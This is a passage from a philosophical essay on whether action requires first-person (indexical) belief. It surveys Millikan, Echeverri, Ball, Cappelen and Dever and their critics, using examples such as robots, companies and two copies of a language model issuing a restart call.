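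That claim also implies when leaving out the self should stop working. If a message could be about anyone, such as a name on a list, then whom it concerns is no longer constant, and the reader has to connect the name with herself before it can guide her. Millikan's @RM would have a role in making this connection, and her critics think Millikan needs an indexical here.

### Echeverri's angry teacher

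*Putting I-Thoughts to Work* (Echeverri 2020) starts from a school memory. A teacher screamed "Please, leave the room!" and Echeverri looked around. He saw Laura, who always had good grades, and Paul, the teacher's nephew. He thought *He is talking to me* and decided to leave.

Some sources of information, such as the sense of where one's limbs are, are always about the person who has them. Others, such as mirrors and speech, may be about anybody. Echeverri calls it *anchoring* when someone takes information from a source that could be about anybody and turns it into a thought about themselves. They can then use that thought in reasoning, along with what they know about themselves from other sources. Echeverri wants to know what the self-concept must refer to, and by what rule, for this to work as reliably as it does. He compares two rules:

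- reflexive rule: each token of *I* in someone's thinking refers to whoever is doing the thinking
- name rule: *Santiago* stands for Santiago

To choose between them, Echeverri uses the idea that a good explanation is neither too loose nor too tight. If Johnny died because a bus hit him, "an object hit him" is too loose, because the object might have been a pillow. "A bus travelling at the speed of light hit him" is too tight, because he would have died at a much lower speed. Echeverri argues that the name rule alone is too loose. Santiago could have a name for Santiago, think *He is talking to Santiago*, and stay in his seat because he doesn't know that he is Santiago. Adding Millikan's direct link to abilities and dispositions rules this out, but Echeverri thinks it makes the explanation too tight. A boy who thinks *He is talking to me* might stay in the room to defy the teacher, or might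 remember earlier bullying and wonder when it will stop. The reflexive rule allows for all of these responses, since in each one the boy takes for granted that the thought is about the person thinking it.

Millikan would agree that an ordinary name is too loose, so the argument depends on whether her link between the self-name and know-how is too tight. It doesn't seem to be, because Echeverri treats the link as a disposition to respond in a certain way, whereas Millikan describes it as knowing how to manage a person. A boy who knows how to walk himself out of a room also knows how to keep himself in it, and he will use that knowledge to stay if he wants to defy the teacher. The bullying case is no harder to explain, because people can reason with names. The boy can think "he is shouting at @S" and "he shouted at @S last week", and go on to wonder when it will stop.

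The reflexive rule doesn't explain action by itself. A machine could begin every line of its log with a symbol that, by rule, refers to whichever machine wrote the line, just as *I* refers to a thinker. But if nothing in the machine reads the log, the entry "this unit is on fire" will not make it do anything. Echeverri could reply that writing a log is not thinking, and that a real self-concept leads to activities that presuppose that thinker and referent are the same. But then something inside the thinker has to connect the concept with those activities, and this connection is what Millikan meant by the concept's role.

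Echeverri is more convincing about whether an indexical must change its reference. The "here" on a map bolted to a station wall refers to the same spot for as long as the map hangs there, but it is still an indexical because its reference depends on where the map is. Echeverri also points out that if all thinkers share one type of self-concept, its reference does vary between thinkers. And he thinks Millikan demands too much by requiring the thinker to identify the referent through the context. Psychologists attribute mental maps to people who never compare marks on a map with landmarks, and a mental indexical might likewise differ from a spoken one in not requiring the thinker to identify its referent this way.

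So the human self-concept may well get its reference by an indexical rule. Millikan would then be wrong about how to classify the self-concept, but it wouldn't follow that action depends on its being indexical. Echeverri doesn't claim that it does. He says that his argument cannot show that a self-concept with this rule is necessary, and he accepts that actions can be explained impersonally, though he thinks indexical explanations are better. He also allows that a person's long-standing picture of themselves, including their birthday, birthplace and deepest convictions, might work like a name.

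### Ball's computational argument

Derek Ball, a philosopher at St Andrews, gives a different argument against mental indexicals. In an unpublished 2010 draft, *Can There Be Indexical Thoughts?*, he argues that if thinking is computation, it cannot involve indexicals of the kind that would explain Perry's cases.

A mechanism that takes in *X* and *if X then Y* and puts out *Y* works only if it can detect that the *X* in both premises is the same type of symbol. Ball generalises this into the constraint that mental symbols with different contents must belong to different types, and that the mechanisms of reasoning must be sensitive to the difference. If the mind had an indexical *that*, with one type and many referents, a mechanism sensitive only to type would conclude from *that is a cat* and *that is a dog* that some animal is both. People don't reason like this, so the mechanism must treat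 the two *that*s as different types. But then Ball sees no more reason to call them one indexical than to call "Anna", "Bill" and "Carla" forms of a single indexical name.

Ball argues that attaching a time to each token of *NOW* does not keep it indexical. If a thinker stored *the meeting starts NOW* with the time the thought occurred, say 2:00, and combined it only with other thoughts from 2:00, then *NOW (2:00)* would just be a name for two o'clock.

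The argument is weakest for "I", as Ball concedes. One person's *I* always refers to that person, so a mechanism that treats every token of it alike will never make a mistake. Ball replies that Perry's cases about "now" and "I" seem to be the same phenomenon, so it would be strange if only one of them involved indexicals. But the two differ in a way that matters for design, since an agent usually remains the same agent while the time keeps changing. Ball's second reply is to ask what could show that my thoughts about myself follow the same rule as your thoughts about yourself. Echeverri tries to show this, and although the argument doesn't refute Millikan, it gives some reason to group self-concepts together.

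Ball's example of intelligent coral that can hardly move but can still think "I am hungry" also causes trouble for Millikan. If a self-name is special because of its links to the thinker's abilities, a creature with almost no abilities should barely have one. Millikan could reply that the coral can still direct its own attention and plans, but this extends "know-how" some way beyond abilities like raising an arm.

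Hamilton Fairley (2021), in *De Se Attitudes and Computation*, tries to save mental indexicals by limiting how much of the mind is computational. On this view, specialised parts of the mind compute, while a non-computational general reasoning system handles context. Even if this works for people, it can't work for a language-model agent, because a computer carries out every step from the prompt to the tool call. Hamilton Fairley also objects to Millikan that a name can fail to refer, and that people can forget whom it refers to, whereas neither seems possible with "I". This is true of ordinary names, but Millikan's self-name @RM could hardly fail to refer while she was using it to move her own arm, so its role seems to provide the same guarantee.

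In his published work, Ball retreats from the claim that indexicals are impossible for a computer. His 2015 response to the philosopher François Recanati, *Indexicality, Transparency, and Mental Files*, describes two ways to build a machine that keeps track of the time. One machine collects information about the present in a temporary file. At each tick of its clock, it copies the contents into a new permanent file and empties the temporary one, so the temporary file works as an indexical *now*. Ball accepts that someone could build this. It would also avoid the bad inferences, because the temporary file would hold nothing from an earlier moment that the machine could combine with later information.

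At each tick, the other machine creates a permanent file labelled with the next number, and it always writes new information to the highest-numbered file. It has no temporary file, and every label names one particular time. Ball argues that we could nevertheless describe the highest-numbered file as a *now* file that becomes permanent when the clock ticks, and that evidence favouring either description is very hard to find.

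If that is right, we can't settle whether an agent has indexical thoughts from how well it keeps track of things alone. But we can find out which file the machine writes to, and why. Ball also describes a computer that has a GPS receiver and stores information about its surroundings in whichever file has a label matching the receiver's output. All the labels are ordinary coordinates, and the computer picks out the one for its own location because of how it uses the receiver.

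## Cappelen and Dever: action explained without the first person

Millikan's active self-name still has a role that no other name has. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever go further. They think an agent can act on entirely third-personal beliefs and desires, and that many actions don't involve any thought about the agent.

In *The Inessential Indexical*, Cappelen and Dever (2013) argue against what they call the impersonal incompleteness claim. An impersonal action explanation cites only beliefs and desires that are not first-personal. According to the claim, every such explanation is necessarily incomplete because it lacks an indexical part. "Necessarily" extends the claim to every possible agent, including gods, robots and companies, so one possible action with a complete impersonal explanation would refute it, however odd the agent.

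A refutation of this kind would leave weaker claims standing, such as Prosser's claim about common human actions.

### François and Nora

Someone is about to shoot François, and he ducks under a table. A defender of the incompleteness claim and its opponents would explain this differently:

| | Personal explanation | Impersonal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | Someone is about to shoot François | Someone is about to shoot François |
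| Belief | I am François | (none) |
| Inferred belief | Someone is about to shoot me | (none) |
| Desire | That nobody shoot me | That nobody shoot François |
| Belief | If I duck under the table, nobody will shoot me | If François ducks under the table, nobody will shoot him |
| Action | I duck under the table | François ducks under the table |

An obvious objection is that François might not know that he is François, and then he would stay where he was. In *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, a reply to their critics, Cappelen and Dever (2017) answer that this is a different case, because their François isn't confused about who he is. This doesn't mean he believes "I am François", since he may have no belief on the matter.

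In the second example, Herman believes that Nora, his daughter, is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He doesn't want her to get hurt, so he closes the door. Nothing in these beliefs and desires mentions Herman, even by name. Cappelen and Dever add that he doesn't need to think of Nora as Herman's daughter either, since he just acts when she is in danger.

This is the better example, because it has no other belief for "I am Herman" to connect with. A defender has to find the first person in the act of closing the door instead, perhaps in a belief that the door is in front of *me*. But Perry's man in the bar needed no mental term for himself to reach for his beer.

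### Why only some intentions lead to action

Removing the first person creates what Cappelen and Dever call the selection problem. If François intends that François duck, a friend across the room could intend the same thing, but she would not duck. People have many third-person intentions and wishes like this. A defender of the first person can say that the ones that move a person's body are those the person thinks of as "mine", but Cappelen and Dever need another answer.

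Cappelen and Dever's answer is the action inventory, the range of actions that an agent is able to perform. An agent's third-person beliefs and desires give rise to third-person intentions. If an intention matches something in the inventory, the agent acts, and otherwise the intention produces no action. François's ducking is in François's inventory but not in his friend's, so the same intention makes him duck but doesn't lead her to act.

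In one statement of the model, the agent acts when he "notices a match". If noticing meant realising that he himself could perform the action, the model would need a first-person belief after all. Tomis Kapitan, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reads it as requiring less, since the agent need not think of the actions in the inventory or be aware of a match. The model works only on this reading. A computer that receives a command for a program it doesn't have will fail to run it without needing any belief about its own abilities.

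Kapitan's main complaint is that the model leaves out deliberation. Suppose Margo is deciding whether to play tennis or stay home. She can do both, so both are in her inventory, and the inventory doesn't determine which she chooses. Kapitan thinks that when she settles on tennis, she intends her *own* playing. He finds it strange to suppose that he could intend to perform the philosopher Saul Kripke's action of releasing Kripke's unpublished papers, although he could intend to do something that would cause Kripke to release them. Gjelsvik (2017), in *Indexicals*, similarly objects that an intentional action can be the conclusion of practical reasoning and that such a conclusion has essentially indexical content.

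Kapitan seems right that Margo doesn't choose by consulting a list of her abilities, but it is less clear that her intention has to be about herself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even if she doesn't intend "Margo plays tennis", she might simply intend *to play tennis*, with no subject. That would be enough if she were choosing only for herself. If she were picking a team, she would have to represent who was to play, and she would need some way to connect her own name on the list to her own body.

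Ninan, Torre and Bermúdez object to the model in other ways, mostly by describing agents who have the same beliefs but act differently. Cappelen and Dever now say they presented the model badly by including only one in the book, because readers took it for a theory of how people act. They meant it as a "proof of concept", a description of one way that action could work. They think there are infinitely many others, which can be produced by taking any theory in which first-person states do some job, removing those states, and imagining a god who does the job instead. When François believes that François is in danger and wants François to be safe, the god sends him under the table. A different god might refuse to do this until François also believed "I am François", but nothing about action makes that extra belief necessary.

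The recipe makes counterexamples very easy to construct. In their most extreme case, Cappelen and Dever imagine a being whose belief that two and two make four, together with a desire for a sandwich, reliably causes it to scratch its nose. They don't rely heavily on this case, because many philosophers hold that beliefs and desires must cause an action in the right way, and a freak connection doesn't qualify. So a convincing counterexample has to resemble ordinary action in the respects that matter.

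### The fielder and the ball

One reason to think that ordinary action must be first-personal is that it depends on where the agent is. Herman can't close the door unless his hand reaches the handle, which depends on where the handle is in relation to him. Cappelen and Dever accept this but deny that he must therefore represent the relation. They call it the overrepresentation fallacy to assume that if an action succeeds only when the agent stands in a certain relation to something, the agent must mentally represent that relation.

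Their example is a baseball player running to catch a high ball. He has to run so that the tangent of the ball's apparent angle of elevation changes at a constant rate. A little algebra shows why. Ignore air resistance, and suppose that the ball is in the air for a time T and that the fielder, running at a steady speed in line with its flight, reaches the landing point just as it comes down. At time t:

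- height of the ball: h = ½ g t (T − t), where g is the acceleration due to gravity
- horizontal gap between fielder and ball: d = c (T − t), where c is the speed at which the gap closes
- tangent of the angle of elevation: h / d = g t / 2c

The factor T − t cancels, so the tangent grows in proportion to time. If the fielder sees its growth speed up, the ball will land behind him, and if he sees it slow down, the ball will land in front.

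Hardly any fielder has beliefs about the rate of change of a tangent. Cappelen and Dever add that he doesn't need unconscious beliefs about it, or even representations in a part of his brain he can't access. It is enough that something in his physical make-up responds to the rate. For example, his visual system might make the ball look a certain way when the rate changes.

The fielder example is a good reply to anyone who infers that an agent has a belief about itself just because its own position matters. The angle the fielder responds to depends on where his eyes are, but nothing in him needs to represent him. The example fits less well with Cappelen and Dever's claim that, at the level of thought, a person using a fax machine needs to represent only the buttons and their objective position in space. Kapitan objects that the user can find the buttons only by their perceived distance and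 direction from herself, helped by her sense of where her own hand is. The fielder example supports Kapitan, since the angle is measured from where the fielder stands, and he could not work out which way to run from the ball's position on a map of the stadium. He still needs agent-relative information, even though he needs no symbol for himself.

### The executive and his assistants

Cappelen and Dever's later models are meant to show what an agent would be like if something else kept track of its surroundings. One is about a chief executive called Jeeve Stobs, who is too busy planning the future of cloud computing to remember where he or his beer is. When he wants a beer he says "Beer!", and an assistant finds one and brings it. When he says "Go to Palo Alto!", an assistant carries him to a car and drives him there. He doesn't need to know where the assistants are, because they make sure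 to stay close. Occasionally they may be out of earshot and nothing will happen, but anyone's intentions can fail in unlucky circumstances.

Stobs may still need to know where his mouth is to give the order. So the assistants install equipment that reads his intentions from his brain, and after that, whenever he wants to make a call, somebody hands him the phone. A harness does something similar for a language model, which only has to write down what should be done.

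The first-person beliefs seem to have moved from Stobs to his assistants, who have to know where *they* are. Cappelen and Dever reply that the incompleteness claim is still false if Stobs acts without first-person beliefs, whatever his assistants believe. One could weaken the claim to say that every action must be explained partly by someone's first-person belief, but Cappelen and Dever suspect that almost any kind of belief would be connected with action by such a loose standard.

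Cappelen and Dever also try to remove first-person beliefs from the staff. Suppose that each assistant has an assistant, so that one plans the email that fires an employee, the next takes over writing it, a third switches on the computer, and so on for ever, with nobody acting without help. They say that someone who thinks action requires first-person beliefs would expect this chain to produce action if some of its members had such beliefs, so the chain itself can't be the problem. This is not very convincing, because if every assistant passes the job on, it is unclear that the email ever gets written, with or without first-person beliefs. Cappelen and Dever admit that infinite regresses are hard to assess.

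*Acting Without Me*, Cappelen and Dever's paper about companies, gives a better reply. They imagine gnomes who live in a person's arm and finger and push a button whenever the person wants to push it. If Perry had ended the supermarket story by saying that he stopped because a gnome inside him had learned its own location, nobody would have understood why he stopped. So the story gives no reason to credit the gnomes with first-person beliefs, and little computers could do their work. Cappelen and Dever suggest that the gnomes are neurons.

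This shows that nobody in the chain has to think "I". But whatever picks up the bottle, whether an assistant, a gnome or a machine, still has to keep track of relations, because it must respond to how far its hand is from the glass.

One may also ask whether Stobs acts or merely gets other people to act. In ordinary speech, someone who orders a beer hasn't fetched it. Cappelen and Dever approach this through basic actions, which a person doesn't perform by doing something else. Jones writes an email by pressing keys and presses a key by moving a finger, but doesn't move the finger by doing anything further. They think that the range of basic actions is wide and grows with practice. When a car skids, an experienced driver just corrects its course, without separately setting out to turn the wheel. On this view, Stobs differs from the driver in having many more basic actions. They say that we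 too are chief executives of our bodies, with our nervous systems as assistants.

That comparison suggests that much human action is impersonal, and Cappelen and Dever suspect that it is. Some of their opponents say they only ever meant to make a claim about human beings, not about all possible agents. Cappelen and Dever answer that philosophers have repeatedly defended the claim about all agents, and that the claim about humans is an empirical one about mechanisms in the human head, which nobody can establish by reflecting on what it is like to move a finger. Such reflection can't establish their own suspicion either, as they accept by calling it an armchair one.

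### Robbie and the label "R"

Cappelen and Dever describe how they would build a robot, Robbie. Robbie has basic actions, such as turning a joint, which fixed programming triggers by sending current along wires. The builders combine these into longer routines called "lift" or "walk". Robbie also has cameras, microphones and a GPS receiver, which produce a map with its origin at the centre of the earth. The map gives coordinates for the objects around Robbie, Robbie's limbs and Robbie itself, which appears as one more object, labelled "R".

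The builders then add a routine called "put book on table". It searches the map for the book nearest to R, runs the motors until the gap between R and the book closes, brings a limb into contact with the book and moves it to the table. So far Robbie only carries out orders, and Cappelen and Dever grant that this may not be action. They therefore add goals, in the form of maps of how the world is to be. Robbie compares its present map with these target maps, and when the present map is close enough to a target, Robbie starts changing the world to match it. Cappelen and Dever see no reason to deny that this is action, and they challenge anyone who does to say what is missing without assuming that action needs the first person.

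On the map, "R" is just one label among others, but the routine for fetching a book always looks up "R", and no other label has this role in Robbie's programming. If an engineer swapped Robbie's label with that of a second robot across the room, Robbie would look for the book nearest to the other robot and run its own motors for the wrong distance. Swapping the labels of two chairs would not cause this kind of error.

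Molyneux and Teller, in *Modeling De Se Belief*, give a reason to think that this makes "R" a first-person symbol. They describe a simple agent that keeps a file on each thing it knows about, containing its beliefs about that thing and its aims for it. If it believes that two files concern the same thing, it links them. One file is headed "Designated Agent". When the agent's reasoning ends in an instruction for somebody, it checks whether that individual's file is linked to the Designated Agent file. If so, it sends the instruction inward and obeys it; otherwise, it broadcasts the instruction to others.

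In the supermarket, such an agent might have "is making a mess" in its file on the man in the loud shirt. Until it links that file to the Designated Agent file, it can only tell the man to deal with his sugar. Once the files are linked, it deals with the sugar itself. Molyneux and Teller hold that a belief is first-personal because it plays this role in setting off action, not because it involves the word "I". Tarzan can express a first-person thought by saying "Tarzan hungry". They quote a later remark of Perry's that what matters is "the function that the first person performs". They stress that their model is far too simple to show how people do this.

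Cappelen and Dever foresee the objection that they have unknowingly given Robbie first-person beliefs. They reply that this could be true only if "first-personal beliefs" meant whatever beliefs are enough to bring about action, which would make the incompleteness claim true by definition and uninteresting. This reply doesn't fully answer Molyneux and Teller, whose test is narrower. Their agent also acts when it reasons about other people, by sending them instructions, but the beliefs that lead to this aren't first-personal. The test picks out one role among several, and "R" appears to have that role or something close to it. In Millikan's terms, "R" is at least a candidate for an active self-name.

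A second reply is more effective. Robbie doesn't need "R". It could track only the positions of its limbs, which might be far from the rest of it. If a limb stays in one place, Robbie doesn't need to track its position either. Suppose builders bolt a gripper to a bench and program it to close whenever a book arrives at a certain point on the map. The gripper is at that point, but nothing in the robot represents this fact. Cappelen and Dever acknowledge that the programmers are relying on the stability of the world to save themselves work. If someone moved the bench without changing the program, the gripper would still close when a book reached the old point, and it would miss the book.

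With the "R" routine, Robbie is a counterexample to the claim that action needs an indexical, as long as "R" works as a name. But this version still has a self-representation with a special role, and a robot that moves about and plans on an impersonal map would be hard to build without one. The other version, the bolted gripper, has no self-representation. It can act without one because its builders fixed its location.

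### Companies

Cappelen and Dever's last model is a kind of agent that already exists, the company. Apple, for example, put an edge-to-edge display on a new iPhone because it wanted a larger market share and believed the display would win customers from Samsung. *Acting Without Me* argues that companies act but have no first-person states, so action doesn't need such states.

To support the claim that companies have no first-person states, the paper considers several accounts of what such a state is. Some philosophers say that it represents where things are relative to the thinker, but it isn't clear that Apple is anywhere in particular, and a display can go on a phone without anyone tracking how far the phone is from head office. Others say that it connects the world with the thinker's body, but Apple has no body in the normal sense. On a third account, it leaves the thinker out while representing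 other things explicitly, but nobody knows how to tell what a company represents explicitly. On a fourth, it comes from a source that can only be about oneself, like the sense of one's own posture. Apple may well have special ways of learning its own profits, but it could act on the figure just as well if it had to read it in the *Wall Street Journal*. A company might even have a policy of never recording information about itself and still buy materials cheaply because it wanted its phones to sell.

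Molyneux and Teller's account isn't among these, and it gives a different result. If Apple's board resolves that Apple will cut its prices, the company's staff change the prices, but if it resolves that Samsung should cut its prices, nothing changes in the shops. The name "Apple" in the company's own minutes does much of what "Designated Agent" does in Molyneux and Teller's model. Cappelen and Dever would probably not object. They say that if first-person states are defined by their effect on action, then of course companies have them, but nothing of philosophical interest follows. Still, it does seem to follow that this special role is common and doesn't depend on anything mysterious, which is much what Molyneux and Teller wanted to show.

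The other premise, that companies really act, is the one most people will doubt. Cappelen and Dever first point out that we say companies plan, lie and attack, and that we praise and blame them for it, which we don't do with refrigerators. A company can also act against what its people want. Suppose every member of Apple's board secretly wants to keep the price of the iPhone up, to damage the company. Each wrongly thinks the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports, so each speaks and votes for a cut. The vote is unanimous, and Apple cuts the price. Even if everyone at Apple died, a program set up in advance could still buy a rival when its share price fell.

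Philosophers have proposed several marks of genuine action that companies might lack. One is that agents know what they are doing without observing it. Cappelen and Dever reply that Apple learns of Samsung's new phone from a press conference or a spy, but doesn't normally learn of its own that way. Another is direct control, and they argue that a company has normal ways of doing things just as a person has a normal way of raising an arm. A third is that acting feels a certain way. Their reply here is the least persuasive, since it relies partly on newspaper phrases such as Apple "fears Android", which are weak evidence that Apple feels anything. But they add that anyone who rules companies out for lack of feeling must explain why feeling would bring with it a need for first-person beliefs. Without that explanation, the objection is about consciousness and doesn't support the essential indexical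 thesis.

The objection that troubles Cappelen and Dever most is to their whole strategy. They have to show that a company's actions are like a person's, but the better they do this, the more natural it becomes to say that the company has whatever first-person states a person has. They compare this problem with one faced by George Berkeley, who argued that tables and chairs are only ideas, and that everything would look the same if they were. A critic can then ask how Berkeley's tables and chairs differ from ordinary ones.

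Cappelen and Dever reject the objection. They think people don't need first-person states to act either, so a company's likeness to people is no reason to ascribe such states to it. If they are wrong, they would settle for a different and weaker conclusion, that there is no substantive difference between having first-person states and lacking them. The only answer to whether Robbie has a belief about itself would then be an account of what its programs do with "R".

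## Whether agents with the same beliefs can act differently

On Cappelen and Dever's account, François and his friend may believe and want exactly the same things, yet only François ducks, because only he can perform the action "François ducks". Their critics suspect that this explanation leaves out a first-personal belief. They doubt that two people who shared every belief and desire that bears on what to do would act differently.

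### Agreeing and acting alike

Explanations by belief and desire normally carry over from one person to another. Ninan (2019), in *De Se Attitudes and Action*, gives the example of Mary, who flaps her arms because she wants Sam to laugh and believes that he will laugh if she does. We would expect other people who want Sam to laugh, and who think that flapping their arms would do it, to be inclined to flap too. Ninan, in *What is the Problem of De Se Attitudes?*, turns this expectation into a principle that he calls Explanation:

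- Suppose that x did α because x had the beliefs p₁, …, pₙ and the desires q₁, …, qₙ. If y has the same beliefs and desires, then, other things being equal, y will also do α.

Ninan pairs Explanation with the principle that two people agree about something when they have beliefs with the same content. The two principles conflict in Perry's case of the hikers. The hikers agree about whom the bear is attacking, so their beliefs have the same content, and we can suppose that both want the man to survive. By Explanation they should act alike, but one curls up and the other runs for help. We could save Explanation by giving their beliefs different contents, but then we would have to deny that they agree about whom the bear is attacking. Ninan concludes that no single content can be both what people share when they agree and what explains their actions.

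Ninan accepts that the shopper with the torn sack doesn't raise this problem, because beliefs expressed with ordinary names lead to the same puzzle, as Spencer argued. But in the bear story, nobody is confused about who anyone is.

Valente (2017), in *What is special about indexical attitudes?*, develops Ninan's argument by asking what it would take to share someone else's first-person belief. Amelia believes something she would express as "I am an aviation pioneer". Berthold might share it in one of two ways, or not at all, and each answer has a cost:

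- Berthold believes of Amelia, "You are an aviation pioneer." Then in an emergency that calls for an aviation pioneer, the same belief sends Amelia running to help and leaves Berthold standing by, so Explanation fails.
- Berthold believes of himself, "I am an aviation pioneer." Then the same belief can be true for her and false for him, and what people believe is no longer simply true or false.
- Berthold can't share the belief. Then it is hard to say what Amelia communicates when she tells him, or what someone who contradicts her is disagreeing with.

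According to Valente, beliefs expressed with ordinary names don't force this choice, because we don't count two people as sharing such a belief if they use different names. This is a good reason to think that first-person beliefs are unusual, but not that every action needs one, a claim Valente calls hopeless. If someone votes for a candidate because she believes the world would be better if everyone did, adding that she believes "I am part of everyone" doesn't improve the explanation.

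### Sorting actions into types

Cappelen and Dever answer Ninan by asking what it means for two people to do the same thing. Each hiker performs his own actions, so Explanation can only mean that they perform actions of the same type, and there are many ways to sort actions into types. Some of them have little to do with what the agents think. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires may do the same thing, and it may be dangerous for one and safe for the other because of where they are. So a principle like Explanation has to specify both how the agents are alike and which types of action this likeness should predict. The two sides choose differently:

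- Ninan: if A and B have the same beliefs and desires, and A does φ(A), then B does φ(B).
- Cappelen and Dever: if A and B have the same beliefs, desires and available actions, and A does φ, then B does φ.

If the bear's victim curls up, Ninan's version wrongly predicts that his companion will curl up too. Cappelen and Dever's version does not predict this, because "the victim curls up" is not an action the companion can perform.

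After that reply, Explanation no longer looks like a truism that everyone must accept. But it is still unclear whether Cappelen and Dever's own principle predicts enough. In Valente's test case, Carlota knows that Nora is in danger and that a call to the police would save her. Carlota wants Nora to be safe, so she calls. Desmond has the same beliefs and the same desire, and any useful principle should predict that he will be disposed to call too. But Desmond can't perform the action "Carlota calls the police", so he and Carlota don't have the same available actions, and the principle predicts nothing about what he will do. If we describe the action simply as calling the police, the principle gives the right prediction for Desmond but the wrong one for Berthold.

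In a footnote, Cappelen and Dever suggest comparing people's beliefs and desires after removing any reference to the believer, which seems to handle both cases. Amelia's belief becomes "… is an aviation pioneer", while Berthold's remains a belief about Amelia, so we have no reason to expect them to act alike. Carlota's and Desmond's beliefs mention neither of them, so we expect both to call. This seems right, but to use it we have to know which of a person's beliefs are about that person. It also fails for someone like Perry in the supermarket, who has a belief about himself without realising it. Cappelen and Dever therefore bring a first-person pattern back into the explanation, as something an observer uses to sort people. It doesn't follow that the people need a special symbol for themselves.

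### Susan's hidden power

Torre (2018), in *In Defense of De Se Content*, attacks the idea that available actions can explain the difference at all. David's trousers catch fire, and Susan, who is standing nearby, sees it. David thinks "My trousers are on fire" and stops, drops and rolls. Susan thinks "Your trousers are on fire" and runs for the fire extinguisher. Torre argues as follows:

1. The two have different first-person beliefs, in the undemanding sense that David would express his with "my" and Susan would not.
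2. People who differ in this way will act differently, or be disposed to.
3. Only a difference in the content of their beliefs can explain this.
4. So the content of their beliefs differs.

Cappelen and Dever reject the third step. They would say that the two share the relevant impersonal beliefs and desires, but only David can perform the action "David stops, drops and rolls".

Torre then imagines that Susan has this ability too, without knowing it. She can cast a spell that makes David stop, drop and roll, or a wireless link connects her neurons to the part of David's brain that controls his movements. The action is now available to her, and she has all the impersonal beliefs and desires that were supposed to explain why David performed it. But she would surely still run for the extinguisher. Torre compares her to someone who waits outside a locked classroom, unaware that the key is in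 his own pocket. Torre argues that Susan lacks a belief she would express as "I am able to make David roll", and that beliefs about one's own available actions are first-personal.

Cappelen and Dever first reply that if David and Susan must differ in first-person content, it follows only that at least one of them acts on a first-person belief, whereas the essential indexical thesis requires this of every possible action. They don't want to concede even the one case, so they also deny that people have to believe they can do something in order to do it. They describe an ultramarathon runner who is certain she won't be able to finish. She wants to finish, and running is the way to do it, so she keeps running and does finish. Another runner has read so much of the philosopher W. V. Quine that she no longer believes any claim about what is possible, including what she can do, but she runs as well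 as before.

The exhausted runner isn't a clear counterexample, because she may still believe she can take the next step. The convert to Quine is a better one, though on Prosser's undemanding notion of belief we could say she still believes she can run, whatever she says about possibility. The examples do at least make it unlikely that people act only on abilities they have consciously recognised.

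Cappelen and Dever then suppose that David, like Susan, has no belief that he can stop, drop and roll. They say that the two now share all their beliefs, including first-personal ones, so Torre can't explain why he rolls and she doesn't either. But their beliefs still differ, because David believes "My trousers are on fire" and Susan doesn't, which is the difference Torre began with. The reply does weaken Torre's explanation of why Susan doesn't use her ability, since David now uses his without believing he has it.

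Cappelen and Dever admit that "a mystery still remains" about why he uses his ability and Susan doesn't use hers. They suggest it is mostly a matter of habit. Babies flail about, stumble on things they can do, and become disposed to repeat the ones that are rewarding, without needing any belief about them. If two people can wiggle their ears, the one who does it at the crucial moment is the one who generally does it. Susan has never practised magic, so it doesn't occur to her to try. They note that her failure to try would be more puzzling if she were a working magician.

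Habit plausibly explains why people roll and run, but not how somebody can start using an ability after being told about it. If a friend hands Susan a note about the wireless link, she may use the link seconds later. So Torre is right that information can make the difference, but it is less clear that the information has to be first-personal. If the note says "Susan can make David roll", she has to recognise her own name. But it might instead say "Picture David rolling and he will roll", which doesn't mention Susan. Anyone could read that and try it, though only she would succeed.

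### Bermúdez's three premises

José Luis Bermúdez argues directly that impersonal explanations of action are always incomplete. Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Understanding 'I'*, a review of his book of that name, set out his premises, which come to this:

1. A set of beliefs and desires doesn't correctly reconstruct an agent's reasoning if some agent could have all of them and not act.
2. An agent who has every belief and desire in an impersonal explanation still won't act if she believes that she is not the person it refers to.
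3. For any impersonal explanation, an agent could have all the beliefs and desires in it and believe that she is not that person.

François might not duck if he thinks he is somebody else. Bermúdez concludes that any explanation of why he ducks must include the belief "I am François."

Cappelen and Dever reply that the first premise would rule out almost every explanation we give. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is water in it. She could have had the same belief and desire while tied to a chair and not picked it up, but the explanation is still good because explanations of action assume normal conditions. Bermúdez could restrict his premises to normal conditions, but then he would have to show that, for every impersonal explanation, being mistaken about who one is counts as normal. Otherwise, Cappelen and Dever argue, the same reasoning would show that every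 explanation of lifting a glass must cite a belief about torture, since Alex wouldn't lift the glass if she believed that doing so would cause everyone on earth to be tortured.

This reply is convincing for people, who rarely forget who they are. But as Cappelen and Dever say, what is normal depends on the kind of agent we are explaining. If hundreds of copies of a program read reports about one another, it may be normal for one copy to mistake itself for another.

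Their other reply is that the second premise applies only to explanations that refer to the agent. Herman's reasons for closing the door don't refer to Herman, so the argument doesn't apply to actions like his, which is enough to defeat a claim about all actions.

François's case is harder, since his beliefs do refer to him. Bermúdez asks why anyone would collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won. Cappelen and Dever answer that it has never occurred to Alex to wonder whether lifting a glass causes torture, and she lifts it anyway. But a belief about torture could only give Alex a reason not to lift the glass, whereas the thought "I have won" gives the winner his reason to go to the desk. Morgan's objection, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is more effective. If the name in the winner's head is what Millikan calls an active self-name,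 which is tied directly to his abilities, then believing that he is not the person it names would come close to believing that he is not himself. But a raffle announcement uses an ordinary name, so he still has to connect that name with his active self-name.

### Two copies and two servers

Nobody can check whether two people have all the same beliefs and desires, but an engineer can come close to arranging this with software. Suppose she runs two copies of one language model, A and B, and removes the randomness that models usually use to choose words. She sends both copies the same text, which reports that server 7 is failing and lists a tool called `restart`. Both write the same tool call, `restart`. A's harness sends the call to server 7, which recovers. B's harness sends it to server 8, which was working until the restart interrupted it.

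In a variant, both harnesses send `restart` to server 7, but the engineer has left the tool out of B's text. A writes `restart`, and B writes that somebody should restart server 7. B is now in Susan's position, with a power it has no information about. Whether the copies do the same thing depends on how we sort their actions:

| Type of action | Same text, different servers | Same server, but only A's text lists the tool |
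|---|---|---|
| Writes `restart` | Both do | Only A does |
| Restarts the server its tool reaches | Both do | Only A does |
| Restarts server 7 | Only A does | Only A does |
| "A restarts server 7" | Only A does, and only A can | Only A does; B could have done "B restarts server 7" |

When the copies have the same text but different servers, an engineer looking for a bug in the model would say that they did the same thing, while the customers on server 8 would say that they didn't. Neither would be wrong. This supports Cappelen and Dever's point that Explanation has no definite meaning until someone chooses how to sort actions. Leaving the agent out of the description doesn't settle that choice, because "restarts the server its tool reaches" is true of both copies and "restarts server 7" is true of only one.

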